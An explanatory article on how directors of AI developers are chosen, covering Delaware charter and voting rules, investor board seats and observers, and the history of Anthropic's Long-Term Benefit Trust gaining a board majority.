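# Who elects the directors of AI developers: investors, founders and mission bodies

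## How a charter decides who picks the directors

A company's directors have legal authority over it. They appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, and they have the final say on most of what the company does. In an ordinary company the stockholders elect all the directors together, so whoever controls most of the votes chooses the whole board. Several developers of advanced AI have moved away from that arrangement. At Anthropic a trust with a public mission elects a majority of the directors, and at OpenAI a nonprofit appoints the directors. xAI, now part of SpaceX, has no such body. Investors and founders have also bargained for board seats, some through special stock and some through private contracts.

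The main document is the certificate of incorporation, or charter, the public founding document that a company files with the state. It sets the company's kinds of stock and the votes that go with each. Delaware's rules on charters matter most because most large US companies, including Anthropic, incorporate there. According to Open Casebook, a free law-school text, every other state has an equivalent of Delaware's central rule on boards.

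### What the board decides and what stockholders decide

That central rule is section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute, under *Board of directors* in the Delaware Code. A board manages the company's business, or directs the people who manage it, unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. In practice the board picks the chief executive and leaves the daily work to the chief executive's staff. It also approves budgets, decides whether to pursue a merger and adopts company-wide policies, which could include rules on when a product is ready for release.

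Directors can use this power abruptly. *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* (Laster, 2013), an opinion of Delaware's Court of Chancery, describes a board meeting on 20 April 2004 at Trados, a maker of translation software. The chief executive lowered his revenue forecast for the year from $33 million to $28 million, and the directors dismissed him at the same meeting. They made the chief technology officer acting president and told him to consult two of the directors before doing anything material. None of this required a stockholder vote.

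Unless the charter or the bylaws (the company's internal rulebook) set another figure, a board needs more than half of its directors present for a quorum, and a motion passes if more than half of those present vote for it. A seven-member board can therefore act on three votes if only four directors attend.

Stockholders have far fewer powers. They elect directors, normally once a year, and can remove them. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's plain-language guide, notes that some major transactions need the stockholders' consent as well as the board's approval; mergers and the sale of nearly all the company's assets are the usual cases. Stockholders can't otherwise direct the company. If they dislike a product's release date, for example, they can't vote to change it, but they can elect new directors who may do so.

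### The default rule and the ways out of it

Unless the charter provides otherwise, every share is common stock, with the same vote and the same claim on what is left after the company has paid everyone else. Preferred stock has rights under the charter that common stock lacks, often a first claim on the proceeds if the company is sold. A company can have several classes of stock, and a class can have several series, typically one for each fundraising round (Series A, Series B and so on). Under the Delaware Code's *Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights* section, a class or series may carry full voting rights, limited voting rights or none.

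If a charter doesn't set its own voting rules, the defaults in the Delaware Code's *Meetings of stockholders* subchapter apply. Each share has one vote, all the voting stock votes on every seat, and the candidates with the most votes win. These rules can give a majority holder every seat. If five seats are open and one holder has 51 of 100 shares, that holder can cast 51 votes for each of five candidates. The holder of the other 49 shares can cast only 49 votes for each of five rivals, so the first holder fills all five seats. A charter can make the result more proportional by allowing cumulative voting, which lets a holder put all their votes on one candidate. With five seats, anyone with more than a sixth of the shares can then be sure of electing one director.

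The simplest departure is for the charter to give a share more or less than one vote, which Section 212(a) permits. Founders who hold ten-vote stock can then outvote investors who own far more of the company, though everyone still votes in the same election.

Section 141(d) goes further by letting a charter give the holders of any class or series of stock the right to elect one or more directors by themselves. Holders of other stock cannot vote for those directors, however many shares they own, and the class need not be worth much. Anthropic's trust, for example, elects directors through its Class T stock. There are few Class T shares, and they have a very small claim on the company's money, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an account by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped design the trust.

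The same subsection lets a charter give some directors more votes than others, such as two votes instead of one. Under the Delaware Code, a majority of the directors then means a majority of their votes. The extra votes also apply in board committees unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise. Counting seats can therefore mislead a reader who doesn't also check how many votes each director has.

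(Section 141(d) also uses the word "class" in a second sense, which causes some confusion. A charter can sort the directors themselves into up to three classes whose terms end in successive years. This is a staggered board. It has nothing to do with classes of stock, but it slows a takeover of the board: with three equal groups, a holder with most of the votes needs two annual meetings to replace most of the directors.)

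A right to elect a director would be worth little if someone else could remove that director soon afterwards. By default, under section 141(k), the holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any director, with or without cause. On a staggered board they need cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. If one class elected a director under the charter, only that class votes on removing that director without cause. This protection does not apply to removal for cause.

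Section 223 of the Delaware Code lets the remaining directors fill an ordinary empty board seat. But if a class of stock elects its own directors, the remaining directors whom that class elected fill its empty seats, even if only one is left. A company's charter or bylaws can change both rules.

Unless the charter forbids it, section 228 lets stockholders act by signing a written consent, without a meeting or prior notice. A trust that owns every share of its class could in principle use this to remove its director at any time. If two people then claim the same seat, the Court of Chancery can decide which of them holds it.

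### Rights in a contract instead of the charter

Stockholders can also settle who fills some seats outside the charter by signing a voting agreement, a private contract in which they promise to vote for directors whom particular parties name. Section 218(c) recognises such agreements if they are in writing and signed by the parties. Open Casebook treats them as a way for small holders to pool their shares against a large one, and notes that the National Venture Capital Association, the investors' trade body, has sample forms in common use. Signers can strengthen the promise by giving someone an irrevocable proxy, a standing authority to cast their votes.

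An investor's right to name a director can look identical from the outside whether it comes from the charter or from a contract. A charter right belongs to the stock and governs everyone who holds shares, while a contract right binds only the people who signed and works only if they hold enough votes between them to elect the director.

The difference is clearest when someone wants to remove a director. The Delaware Code's special rules on removal and vacancies apply to a class that has its right to elect "by the certificate of incorporation". They do not protect a director whose seat comes from a contract. By default, any majority of the voting shares can remove that director, and the investor who chose him or her must go to court to hold the signers to their promise. The signers can also amend the contract on whatever terms they agreed, while section 242 of the Delaware Code gives a class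 a separate vote on a charter amendment that would harm its special rights.

### Whom a director has to serve

However they are chosen, directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation, for the ultimate benefit of its stockholders as a whole. They don't owe these duties to the particular holders who chose them, so an investor's director may not run the company for that investor.

The Trados litigation tested this rule. Investment firms had designated five of the company's seven directors. In 2005 the board sold Trados for $60 million. Managers received the first $7.8 million under a bonus plan. The preferred stockholders received the remaining $52.2 million, which was less than the $57.9 million they were entitled to before the common stockholders could be paid, so the common stockholders received nothing. A common stockholder sued, arguing that the board should have kept the company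 going and tried to create value for the common stockholders.

Laster held that directors must seek to maximise the corporation's value for its residual claimants, who take what is left after the company has met its contracts. In a company with both common and preferred stock, these are generally the common stockholders. The special rights of preferred stock are contractual, so a board must honour them but has no duty to ensure that they produce a return. Laster rejected some scholars' reading of an earlier case, under which a board elected by the preferred stockholders could favour them at the common stockholders' expense.

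Laster then examined each director. Three were also fiduciaries of venture funds that would be paid on the preferred stock, so they owed loyalty to two groups whose interests had diverged. The two managers on the board gained personally from the sale. In all, six of the seven directors were not disinterested and independent, so the defendants had to prove that the sale was entirely fair in both process and price. Laster found that the process was unfair, but the defendants still won. Under the company's own business plan, the common stock had no economic value before the sale, so its holders received the substantial equivalent of what they already had.

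Courts do enforce the rule, but slowly and not very strictly. Judgment came eight years after the sale, and the plaintiff recovered nothing for his stock. Courts are even more lenient when directors have no conflict of interest. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors acted in good faith and on an informed basis, and ask only whether the decision had some rational basis. Two honest directors can reach opposite conclusions about the same product launch and both be protected from liability, which is a large part of why it is worth bargaining over who picks them.

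### Public benefit corporations and mission bodies

A public benefit corporation (PBC) gives its directors even more discretion. It is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit, and the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated benefit. The benefit in Anthropic's charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity.

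The statute does not rank the three interests that directors must balance. A director meets this duty if the balancing decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one "that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Almost any considered decision to release or delay an AI model would meet this standard.

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and in a private company they must own at least 2% of the outstanding shares, individually or together. In a company worth $100 billion, that is about $2 billion of stock. Once the company's shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million of stock is enough if that is less than 2%. Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the balance, even if the company's conduct harms them, because directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit. A PBC must send its stockholders a progress report every two years, but it has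 to publish the report only if its charter or bylaws require that.

The PBC rules do not cover the election of directors, so ordinary corporate law applies. Unless a PBC's charter provides otherwise, stockholders who care only about returns can elect the entire board and replace any director who they think gives the public benefit too much weight. Anthropic made this argument about its own corporate form in 2023, writing that PBC status made it lawful for directors to weigh the public interest but did not make them accountable to anyone except stockholders.

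Mission bodies are an attempt to close that gap. A mission body is a trust or nonprofit that holds power over a company in order to protect a stated public purpose. Examples are Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the board of OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Anthropic described its trust as "a different kind of stockholder", which is a fair description because the trust elects directors through a class of stock, much as an investor might. The directors it elects owe the same balancing duty as the director elected by investors. They are not legally required to take orders from the trust, though they know it can decline to re-elect them.

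Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange treat a listed company as a "controlled company" when one person, group or other company holds more than half of the voting power for the election of directors. Such a company may opt out of some governance rules, including the requirement that most directors be independent of the company, but it must still have an independent audit committee. Controlled status does not mean that the controlling holder elects every director, because the charter may reserve some seats for another class to fill without that holder's vote.

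### An invented five-seat board

Larkfield is a made-up AI developer organized as a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its founders own 45 million of the 60 million shares of common stock, and employees own the other 15 million. Investors own 40 million shares of preferred stock. A mission trust owns all 100 shares of a third class, Class M, which votes only on the directors reserved for that class. When common and preferred stock vote together, each share has one vote.

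| Seat | Who elects the director | Where the right comes from | Who can remove the director without cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | The mission trust, as sole holder of Class M | Charter | The mission trust |
| 3 | Preferred stockholders, voting alone | Charter | Preferred stockholders |
| 4 | Common stockholders, voting alone; the founders have 45 million of the 60 million votes | Charter | Common stockholders |
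| 5 | Common and preferred together; most have signed a promise to vote for whoever is chief executive | General vote, plus a voting agreement | Common and preferred together |

If common and preferred shares voted together for every seat, the founders would need just over 5 million extra votes to fill the whole board. Under Larkfield's charter, they can be sure of only one seat, and nobody can fill three alone. The trust's two directors need the support of at least one other director to carry a vote of the full board.

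Under the default rule, if the director in seat 1 resigns, the director in seat 2 can choose the replacement alone. If the director in seat 3 resigns, the preferred stockholders have to vote on a replacement because they elected none of the other directors.

The signers have promised to elect whoever is chief executive to seat 5, and the board appoints the chief executive. So any three directors who agree to replace the chief executive also, in effect, choose who fills that seat, provided the signers keep their promise and have enough votes to remove a predecessor who won't leave.

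The table is also based on one vote per director. If Larkfield's charter gave the directors in seats 1 and 2 two votes each, the five directors would have seven votes in total, and the trust's directors would cast four of them.

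## Seats elected by preferred-stock investors

Larkfield's seat 3, which the preferred stockholders fill by themselves, is an ordinary investor seat. At a real company, the lead investor in a funding round negotiates the price and usually puts in the most money. That investor asks for a director in the term sheet, a short and mostly non-binding summary of the deal. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody, the term sheet usually sets the size of the board and the investors' representation on it, and a voting agreement then formalises those terms.

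### The charter clause and the naming right

Lawyers write the seat into two documents, the charter and the voting agreement, and the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) publishes a model of each. According to the recitals to NVCA's *[Amended and Restated] Voting Agreement* (2025), the charter has the preferred stockholders elect one director "exclusively and as a separate class", the common stockholders elect two, and the two groups together elect the rest. In the joint vote, each preferred share has as many votes as the common shares its holder could exchange it for, which is called voting on an as-converted basis.

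The charter clause gives the seat to a class of stock rather than to the lead investor, who may own only part of that class. If the lead investor owns 30% of the preferred stock, the other preferred stockholders could combine to elect someone else. The model voting agreement addresses this by letting a named investor choose the director. Everyone who signs promises to vote all their shares for the person that investor designates "from time to time", so the investor can change its choice later. Only the other preferred stockholders' promises matter for this seat, since the common stockholders have no vote on it.

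Small changes to the wording can alter who has the right to name directors. *Salamone*, a case that reached the Delaware Supreme Court, arose from Westech Capital Corporation's use of NVCA's form in a Series A round of about $7.4 million. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Supreme Court Interprets Private Company Voting Agreement* recounts that the parties changed the form's phrase "the holders of a majority of the Shares" to "the majority of the holders of the Series A Preferred Stock". If one investor has 60 shares and four others have 10 each, the first investor holds a majority of the shares, but the other four are a majority of the holders.

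### How an investor loses the seat

An investor normally keeps the right to name a director only while it holds a minimum stake. NVCA offers two ways to set that minimum. The investor and its affiliates must keep either a set number of preferred shares, adjusted for stock splits and similar events, or a set percentage of all the company's stock, on an as-converted basis.

The two tests can give very different results at a company that keeps raising money. Suppose an investor owns 10 million of a company's 100 million shares. If the test is 5 million shares, the investor keeps the right until it sells more than half its stake. If the test is 5% of the company, the investor can lose the right without selling anything. Once later rounds bring the total to 220 million shares, its 10 million are about 4.5%. Anthropic had reached Series H by May 2026, so an early investor would have had many rounds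 in which its stake could fall below a percentage threshold.

An investor whose holding falls below the minimum loses its right to name a director, but the seat remains. Under the model agreement, whoever has the vote under the charter then fills it, so the preferred stockholders still elect that director but can choose anyone. The NVCA model charter separately ends the whole class's right to elect directors once fewer than a stated number of preferred shares remain. Under the 2025 model agreement, an investor also loses its naming right if it becomes the target of certain government sanctions.

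An investor that still has the right to name a director can also replace that director at any time. If it requests removal in writing, every signer must vote for it. Without such a request, the signers generally may not vote to remove the director while the naming right lasts, though NVCA includes optional wording that would let them do so for cause. These terms give the investor considerable practical influence over a director who, as the Trados case confirmed, owes loyalty to the whole corporation.

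NVCA also departs from Delaware's default rule, which lets the remaining directors fill an empty seat. Its main text allows only the person with the right to name that director to choose a replacement, through the signers' votes. Its drafting notes warn that a director who stops turning up still holds the seat until they properly resign or are removed, so a written decision that needs every director's signature will probably be ineffective without theirs.

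### Conversion, and how much control investors get

Preferred-stock investors usually lose their right to elect a director when the company goes public. Under the NVCA model charter, all preferred stock converts automatically into common stock in a public offering that meets an agreed minimum price and size. A specified majority of the preferred stockholders can also trigger conversion earlier. After conversion, no separate class remains to elect the preferred director. The model voting agreement also ends at the public offering. The director may well stay on, but the investor needs other stockholders' votes to keep that person on the board unless it has negotiated a new contract.

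In *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (2003), Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg studied the contracts behind 213 investments by 14 venture capital firms in 119 companies. The contracts set financial claims, board seats, votes and other control rights separately, and often tied them to the company's performance. If a company did badly, the venture investors gained full control. If it did very well, they kept their financial stake but gave up most of their control rights.

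Kaplan and Strömberg also counted who had a majority of the board:

| Who controlled the board | Share of investments |
|---|---|
| Venture investors | 25% |
| Founders | 14% |
| Neither | 61% |

Even in conventional venture deals, investors usually lacked a board majority, and in most cases a disputed vote could depend on directors who belonged to neither side. The sample is old and covers companies far smaller than today's leading AI developers, whose founders have had much more bargaining power than most. It's a reasonable guide to how investors and founders divide boards when neither side can dictate terms, but not to what a typical AI developer has agreed to, and it includes nothing like Anthropic's trust.

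### Observers

An investor without a board seat may get an observer, who attends board meetings and receives board papers but has no vote. The right usually comes from a contract with the company. NVCA's model wording lets the company withhold papers or send the observer out of the room to protect legal privilege or trade secrets, or to avoid a conflict of interest. An observer can still try to persuade directors and hear about plans early, which may be most of what an investor wants.

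Observers also avoid most of a director's legal responsibilities. In *Obasi Investment v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals* (2019), a US federal appeals court held that investors could not sue two board observers over errors in a company's offering documents as though they were directors. A firm had placed the observers on the company's board before its public offering. They couldn't vote, stockholders couldn't vote them out, and their loyalty was to the firm that placed them.

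Microsoft had the best-known board observer at an AI developer. It had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. After Altman returned, OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer position. Microsoft gave it up in July 2024, telling OpenAI that the new board had made enough progress that the role was no longer necessary. Competition authorities in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom were examining the partnership at the time, so it's hard to know how far Microsoft's stated reason explains the decision. OpenAI then stopped having investor observers and said it would hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors instead.

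### Why the largest backers often have no seat

Competition law is one reason for a large technology company to stay off an AI developer's board. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust statute, bars the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, with exceptions for small companies and small overlaps in sales. US enforcers apply the rule to organisations as well as people, so a company can't necessarily avoid it by sending a different employee to each board. Google and Anthropic both sell general-purpose AI models, so a Google executive on Anthropic's board would be an obvious target for enforcement.

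It's less clear whether the ban covers observers, because section 8 mentions only directors and officers. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department argued, in a filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that competitors should not be able to get around the ban by using observers. The court did not have to accept their argument.

There are other reasons for a cloud company to forgo a board seat or voting stock. Its director would owe loyalty to the AI developer even while the developer negotiated prices with the director's own employer. Under US accounting rules, a board seat can also be evidence of significant influence, which may require the backer to include a share of the developer's losses in its own results. Buying non-voting stock generally doesn't require the advance notice to US competition authorities that a large purchase of voting stock does.

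A large investor can also get much of what it wants by contract. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had acquired substantial equity and, in some cases, shares of revenue. They also had, to varying degrees, consultation rights, some control rights and some exclusivity. The developers had agreed to spend much of the money on their partners' cloud services, and the partners could get access to sensitive technical and business information.

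The staff warned that such deals could affect other companies' access to computing power and engineers and make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers. They did not find that any of the three partnerships had broken the law. Their list of contract rights is more useful for understanding who controls a developer, because none of those rights depends on electing a director. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority reached a similar view in March 2025, concluding that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but not control of it.

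Anthropic's arrangements with Amazon and Google give these investors especially little voting power relative to their investment. Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights, board seat or board observer, according to court filings that *The New York Times* reported in March 2025. After its listing, Anthropic limits investors' voting power through Class N common stock. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, describes the holders as mainly strategic business partners. Their shares have the same economic rights as the Class A stock that the public can buy, but no votes except where the law requires them.

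Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund also holds them, having received 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company. Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* gave an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion in October, at which a 12% stake would be worth $180 billion.

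Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares if the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. The new votes would dilute those of existing Class A holders but not those of the founders, whose single Class F share always has 50.1% of the general vote. Even if Amazon sold its whole stake, the buyers couldn't outvote the founders.

Amazon and Google still have leverage. Rijo describes funding agreements under which Anthropic must reach certain milestones to receive money from each company, and Google can tie $30 billion to revenue targets. Such terms could put commercial pressure on the board regardless of who elects it. The public versions of the contracts omit the revenue targets, so outsiders can't judge how demanding they are.

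### Anthropic's investor seat

When Anthropic raised its Series C round in May 2023, it created one board seat for Series C and later investors to fill. Anthropic said the seat would ensure that the board heard investors' views directly. Yasmin Razavi, a general partner at Spark Capital, the venture firm that led the round, took the seat.

The 2024 version of Anthropic's charter let the "Electing Preferred Holders" elect one of five directors, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, which used a copy obtained from the State of Delaware. Holders of voting common stock elected another, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was due to elect the remaining three by November 2024. AI Lab Watch could not tell from the charter who the Electing Preferred Holders were. The charter also provided for non-voting preferred stock, so owning preferred stock did not guarantee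 general voting rights.

By October 2026 the board had seven seats. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, went through the charter that was then in force:

| Who elected the directors | Seats | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| Common stockholders | 2 | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei |
| Voting preferred stockholders | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, with one seat vacant |

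Razavi's formal title was Electing Preferred Director, and loops found only one special power attached to it in the charter. A simple majority of the board could issue new stock that the charter had already authorised, but certain issues, such as stock for a new employee option plan, triggered anti-dilution protection unless she approved them. This protection typically lets preferred stock convert into more common shares. Earlier versions of the charter had given her more influence, because some decisions, listed in a private agreement, needed approval from either her or 61% of the directors. She may have had other powers under the investors' rights agreement, which was not public when loops wrote.

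The investor seat never went to the largest investor. No venture firm owns more than 2% of Anthropic, according to Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic’s Cap Table*, which cites investor documents and half a dozen sources. One of those sources said Anthropic had told investors it was keeping venture firms below that level so that none would have outsized control. On those figures, Razavi's firm owned a much smaller part of Anthropic than Google did, yet one of its partners had a vote on the board while Google had no representative at board meetings.

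Anthropic's preferred stock converted into common stock in November 2026, as part of the listing. The offering closed on 20 November, when Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each. The conversion eliminated the separate group of stockholders that had elected Razavi. It also ended her power over anti-dilution protection, since no preferred stock remained to protect.

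Razavi stayed on the board after the listing and has since been its only outside investor, according to Ciobanu (2026), in *Povestea de succes a lui Yasmin Razavi, tânăra născută în Iran*, a profile on the Romanian news site HotNews. But different stockholders now decide whether she keeps her seat, because under the November registration statement, every director not chosen by the trust is elected in the general stockholder vote. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a second-hand account of the final prospectus, describes the same division.

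Class A stockholders, including former preferred stockholders, share the other 49.9% of the general vote. The founders can therefore use their Class F vote to keep Razavi on the board or block her re-election, even if every other stockholder disagrees.

Spark could still have a claim to the seat if the founders promised by contract to vote for its nominee. Such a promise could appear in the stockholders' agreement that Rijo lists among the documents Anthropic filed in October. Without such a promise, Razavi is an investor whose seat depends on the founders.

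## The schedule that gave Anthropic's Trust a board majority

The founders' vote now decides who fills the seats of Razavi, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei. The Long-Term Benefit Trust fills the other four seats on Anthropic's board. In November 2024 the Trust gained the right to choose most of the directors, but its choices didn't make up a majority of the board until April 2026. By October one of them had left, leaving three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by others.

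### A trust with no beneficiaries

Anthropic's Trust is a purpose trust, a form that Delaware allows by statute. It has no beneficiaries, the particular people for whom trustees ordinarily hold property and who can sue them for misusing it. Its trustees must instead use their powers to serve a stated purpose, which matches the company's own, according to Morley and colleagues. They must ensure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects.

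Because the Trust has no beneficiaries, someone else must be able to enforce its terms. The Trust Agreement, which governs the trustees, gives this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. AI Lab Watch worried in 2024 that this sounded like an easy way for Anthropic or its stockholders to subvert the Trust. A right to enforce a trust is narrower than a right to give its trustees orders, and a court would presumably ask only whether the trustees had kept to their broad purpose. But the agreement wasn't public, so outsiders couldn't tell how far the right went. Morley and colleagues mention no similar right for members of the public, although the Trust exists partly to protect them.

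Five voting trustees make the Trust's decisions. A Delaware trust institution also serves as administrative trustee, with a few powers meant to keep the Trust under Delaware's law and courts. Anthropic's board chose the first five voting trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees have chosen new members since then. Terms last one year, so the trustees reconsider each year whether a colleague should stay.

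Trustees own no Anthropic stock and receive no share of its profits. Anthropic pays them only for their time and service. They can ask the company for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their task, but the company can refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense that clearly exceeds the benefit.

The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before they appoint a new trustee. This gives the people whom the Trust is supposed to check some influence over its membership. The trustees make the final choice, but a candidate whom management strongly opposed would probably have trouble being appointed.

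### Who the trustees are

The Trust's membership has changed so often that accounts written a few months apart give different names. Nine people had served by the end of October 2026:

| Trustee | Position when appointed | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | Still serving |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute | 2023 | December 2023 |
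| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | June 2025 | Still serving |
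| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist | October 2026 | Still serving |

Lichtenberg says Bernanke joined in June, but Anthropic announced his appointment on 9 July. Stubbs was appointed on 21 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. If these dates are right, the Trust has not had a full five trustees since Matheny left in December 2023, and has had only three for long periods.

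Some of the departures were meant to avoid conflicts of interest. According to a comment on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Matheny left because RAND's policy work might conflict with his role, and Christiano took a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

Cuéllar's departure is more awkward for a body meant to be independent. After less than seven months as a trustee, he became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, reporting to Daniela Amodei, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. Trustees can't own stock in the company, but they may still hope for a job there, and its executives can offer them one. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee.

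Critics have also questioned the trustees' expertise. Anthropic describes the Trust as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Christiano was the clearest specialist in AI safety, and none of the four trustees serving in October 2026 had built a career in that field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The gap matters less because the trustees' main task is to choose directors, not to decide whether a particular model is safe, and they can ask for advice. But they also have to judge whether those directors are handling safety well, which is hard without some knowledge of the subject.

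### What Class T stock does

The Trust's power over the board comes from its Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove the Class T directors and entitles it to advance notice of some major company actions. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, the stock has no vote on general stockholder matters and no economic rights. In 2023 it still had a small claim on the company's money. Now the Trust has no financial reason to prefer a director who would raise the share price.

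Lichtenberg reports that on 17 September 2026 a reverse split merged every thousand of the Trust's Class T shares into one, leaving it with a single share. The Trust's power stayed the same, because the right to elect directors belongs to the class as a whole and the Trust is its only holder.

Issuing new stock doesn't weaken this right either, because the Trust elects the same number of directors however many shares others own. Class T stock has no expiry date and, on AI Lab Watch's reading of the 2024 charter, would last until the Trust chose to convert it. Anthropic has planned for the stock passing to someone who isn't bound by its mission. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose in that case.

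The S-1 describes the Class T directors as a majority of the "authorized" members of the board. Authorized seats include empty ones, so the Trust can have the right to fill most of the seats while its directors are a minority of those serving.

The Trust also can't run the company itself. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, it has no direct power to dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. Only the board can do that. On a full board, the four Class T directors could outvote the other three. If they refused to act, the Trust could replace them with people it thought more likely to agree. Even this wouldn't guarantee his dismissal, since directors don't have to follow the Trust's orders.

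### Why control came in stages

Anthropic's Series A documents in 2021 provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", a forerunner of the Trust that was due to elect its first director in 2023. Before then, Anthropic's lawyers and advisers looked for weaknesses in the plan and improved its legal structure. When the Series C round closed in May 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock for the new Trust.

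The Trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two and finally three. Each increase would come after a set period or once Anthropic had raised a set amount of money. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, by about May 2027, regardless of fundraising.

Without the time limit, the Trust could have waited indefinitely if Anthropic had raised little money. The fundraising milestones guard against a different risk, that Anthropic would become a very large company while the Trust still elected only one director.

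According to AI Lab Watch, the Trust would be able to elect two of the five directors from July 2024 and three from November 2024. The charter called the November date the "Final Phase-In Date". It was about two and a half years before the latest date Anthropic had announced, presumably because the company had reached its fundraising milestones early.

Anthropic gave two reasons for phasing the Trust in. One was that the Trust was an experiment, and the company wanted to be able to correct its design. A mistake in the rules would do less damage while the Trust elected one director than after it elected three.

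The other reason was Anthropic's hypothesis that a young company often works best with simple governance and few parties to consult. It thought outside checks become more important as a company matures, because the company has larger effects on people who never agreed to deal with it (externalities). Anthropic's examples for AI included national security risks, large-scale economic disruption and threats to humanity as a whole. Fundraising milestones fit this reasoning fairly well, since the money a developer has raised is a rough guide to how large a model it can train and how many people it can reach.

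The argument is reasonable, but a company chooses its senior staff and signs its first big contracts with investors and cloud providers in its early years. A Trust that gains its majority later inherits those choices, and some of them are hard to undo. The gradual schedule was probably also easier for investors to accept in 2023, though Anthropic did not give that as a reason.

### The seats it could fill and the seats it filled

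A charter can set the date on which the Trust may elect another director, but the trustees still have to find someone and elect them. The table compares the seats available to the Trust with the seats it had filled. The figures for available seats up to May 2025 assume that the five-seat charter from 2024 was still in force.

| Date | Event | Seats the Trust could fill | The Trust's choices among directors then serving |
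|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Planned date of the Trust's first election | 1 of 5 | None |
| May 2024 | Anthropic announces Jay Kreps | 1 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| July 2024 | Second seat becomes available | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| November 2024 | Third seat becomes available | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings joins | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell joins | A majority | 3 of 6 |
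| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan joins | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| October 2026 | Kreps has left and his successor is still to be chosen | 4 of 7 | 3 of 6 |

Kreps, the Trust's first director, co-founded Confluent, a data software company. He joined the Amodeis and Razavi, which made four directors.

Hastings co-founded Netflix and ran it for more than 25 years. He had served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft. According to Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025), Shah said the Trust chose him for his leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to addressing the challenges AI poses for society. Hastings had recently given $50 million to Bowdoin College for a research programme on AI and humanity.

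Liddell was the chief financial officer of Microsoft and later an official in Donald Trump's first White House. In Anthropic's announcement, he said the governance of transformative technologies matters as much as the technologies themselves.

Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's appointment gave the Trust's directors a majority on the board. Narasimhan is a physician who runs the drug company Novartis and has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. Daniela Amodei compared that work with Anthropic's task of getting a powerful technology to people safely and at scale.

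All four have been top executives at large companies. They know how boards work and how to question a chief executive, and Narasimhan has experience of needing a regulator's approval before selling a product. None was known mainly for work on AI safety, so Mowshowitz's complaint about the trustees could also apply to the directors they chose.

### What an empty seat does to a vote

Between November 2024 and May 2025, the Trust had the right to elect three of the five directors, enough to win any vote of the full board, but it had elected only Kreps. With one seat empty and four directors present, a motion needed three votes, so Kreps had to persuade two of the three directors the Trust had not chosen.

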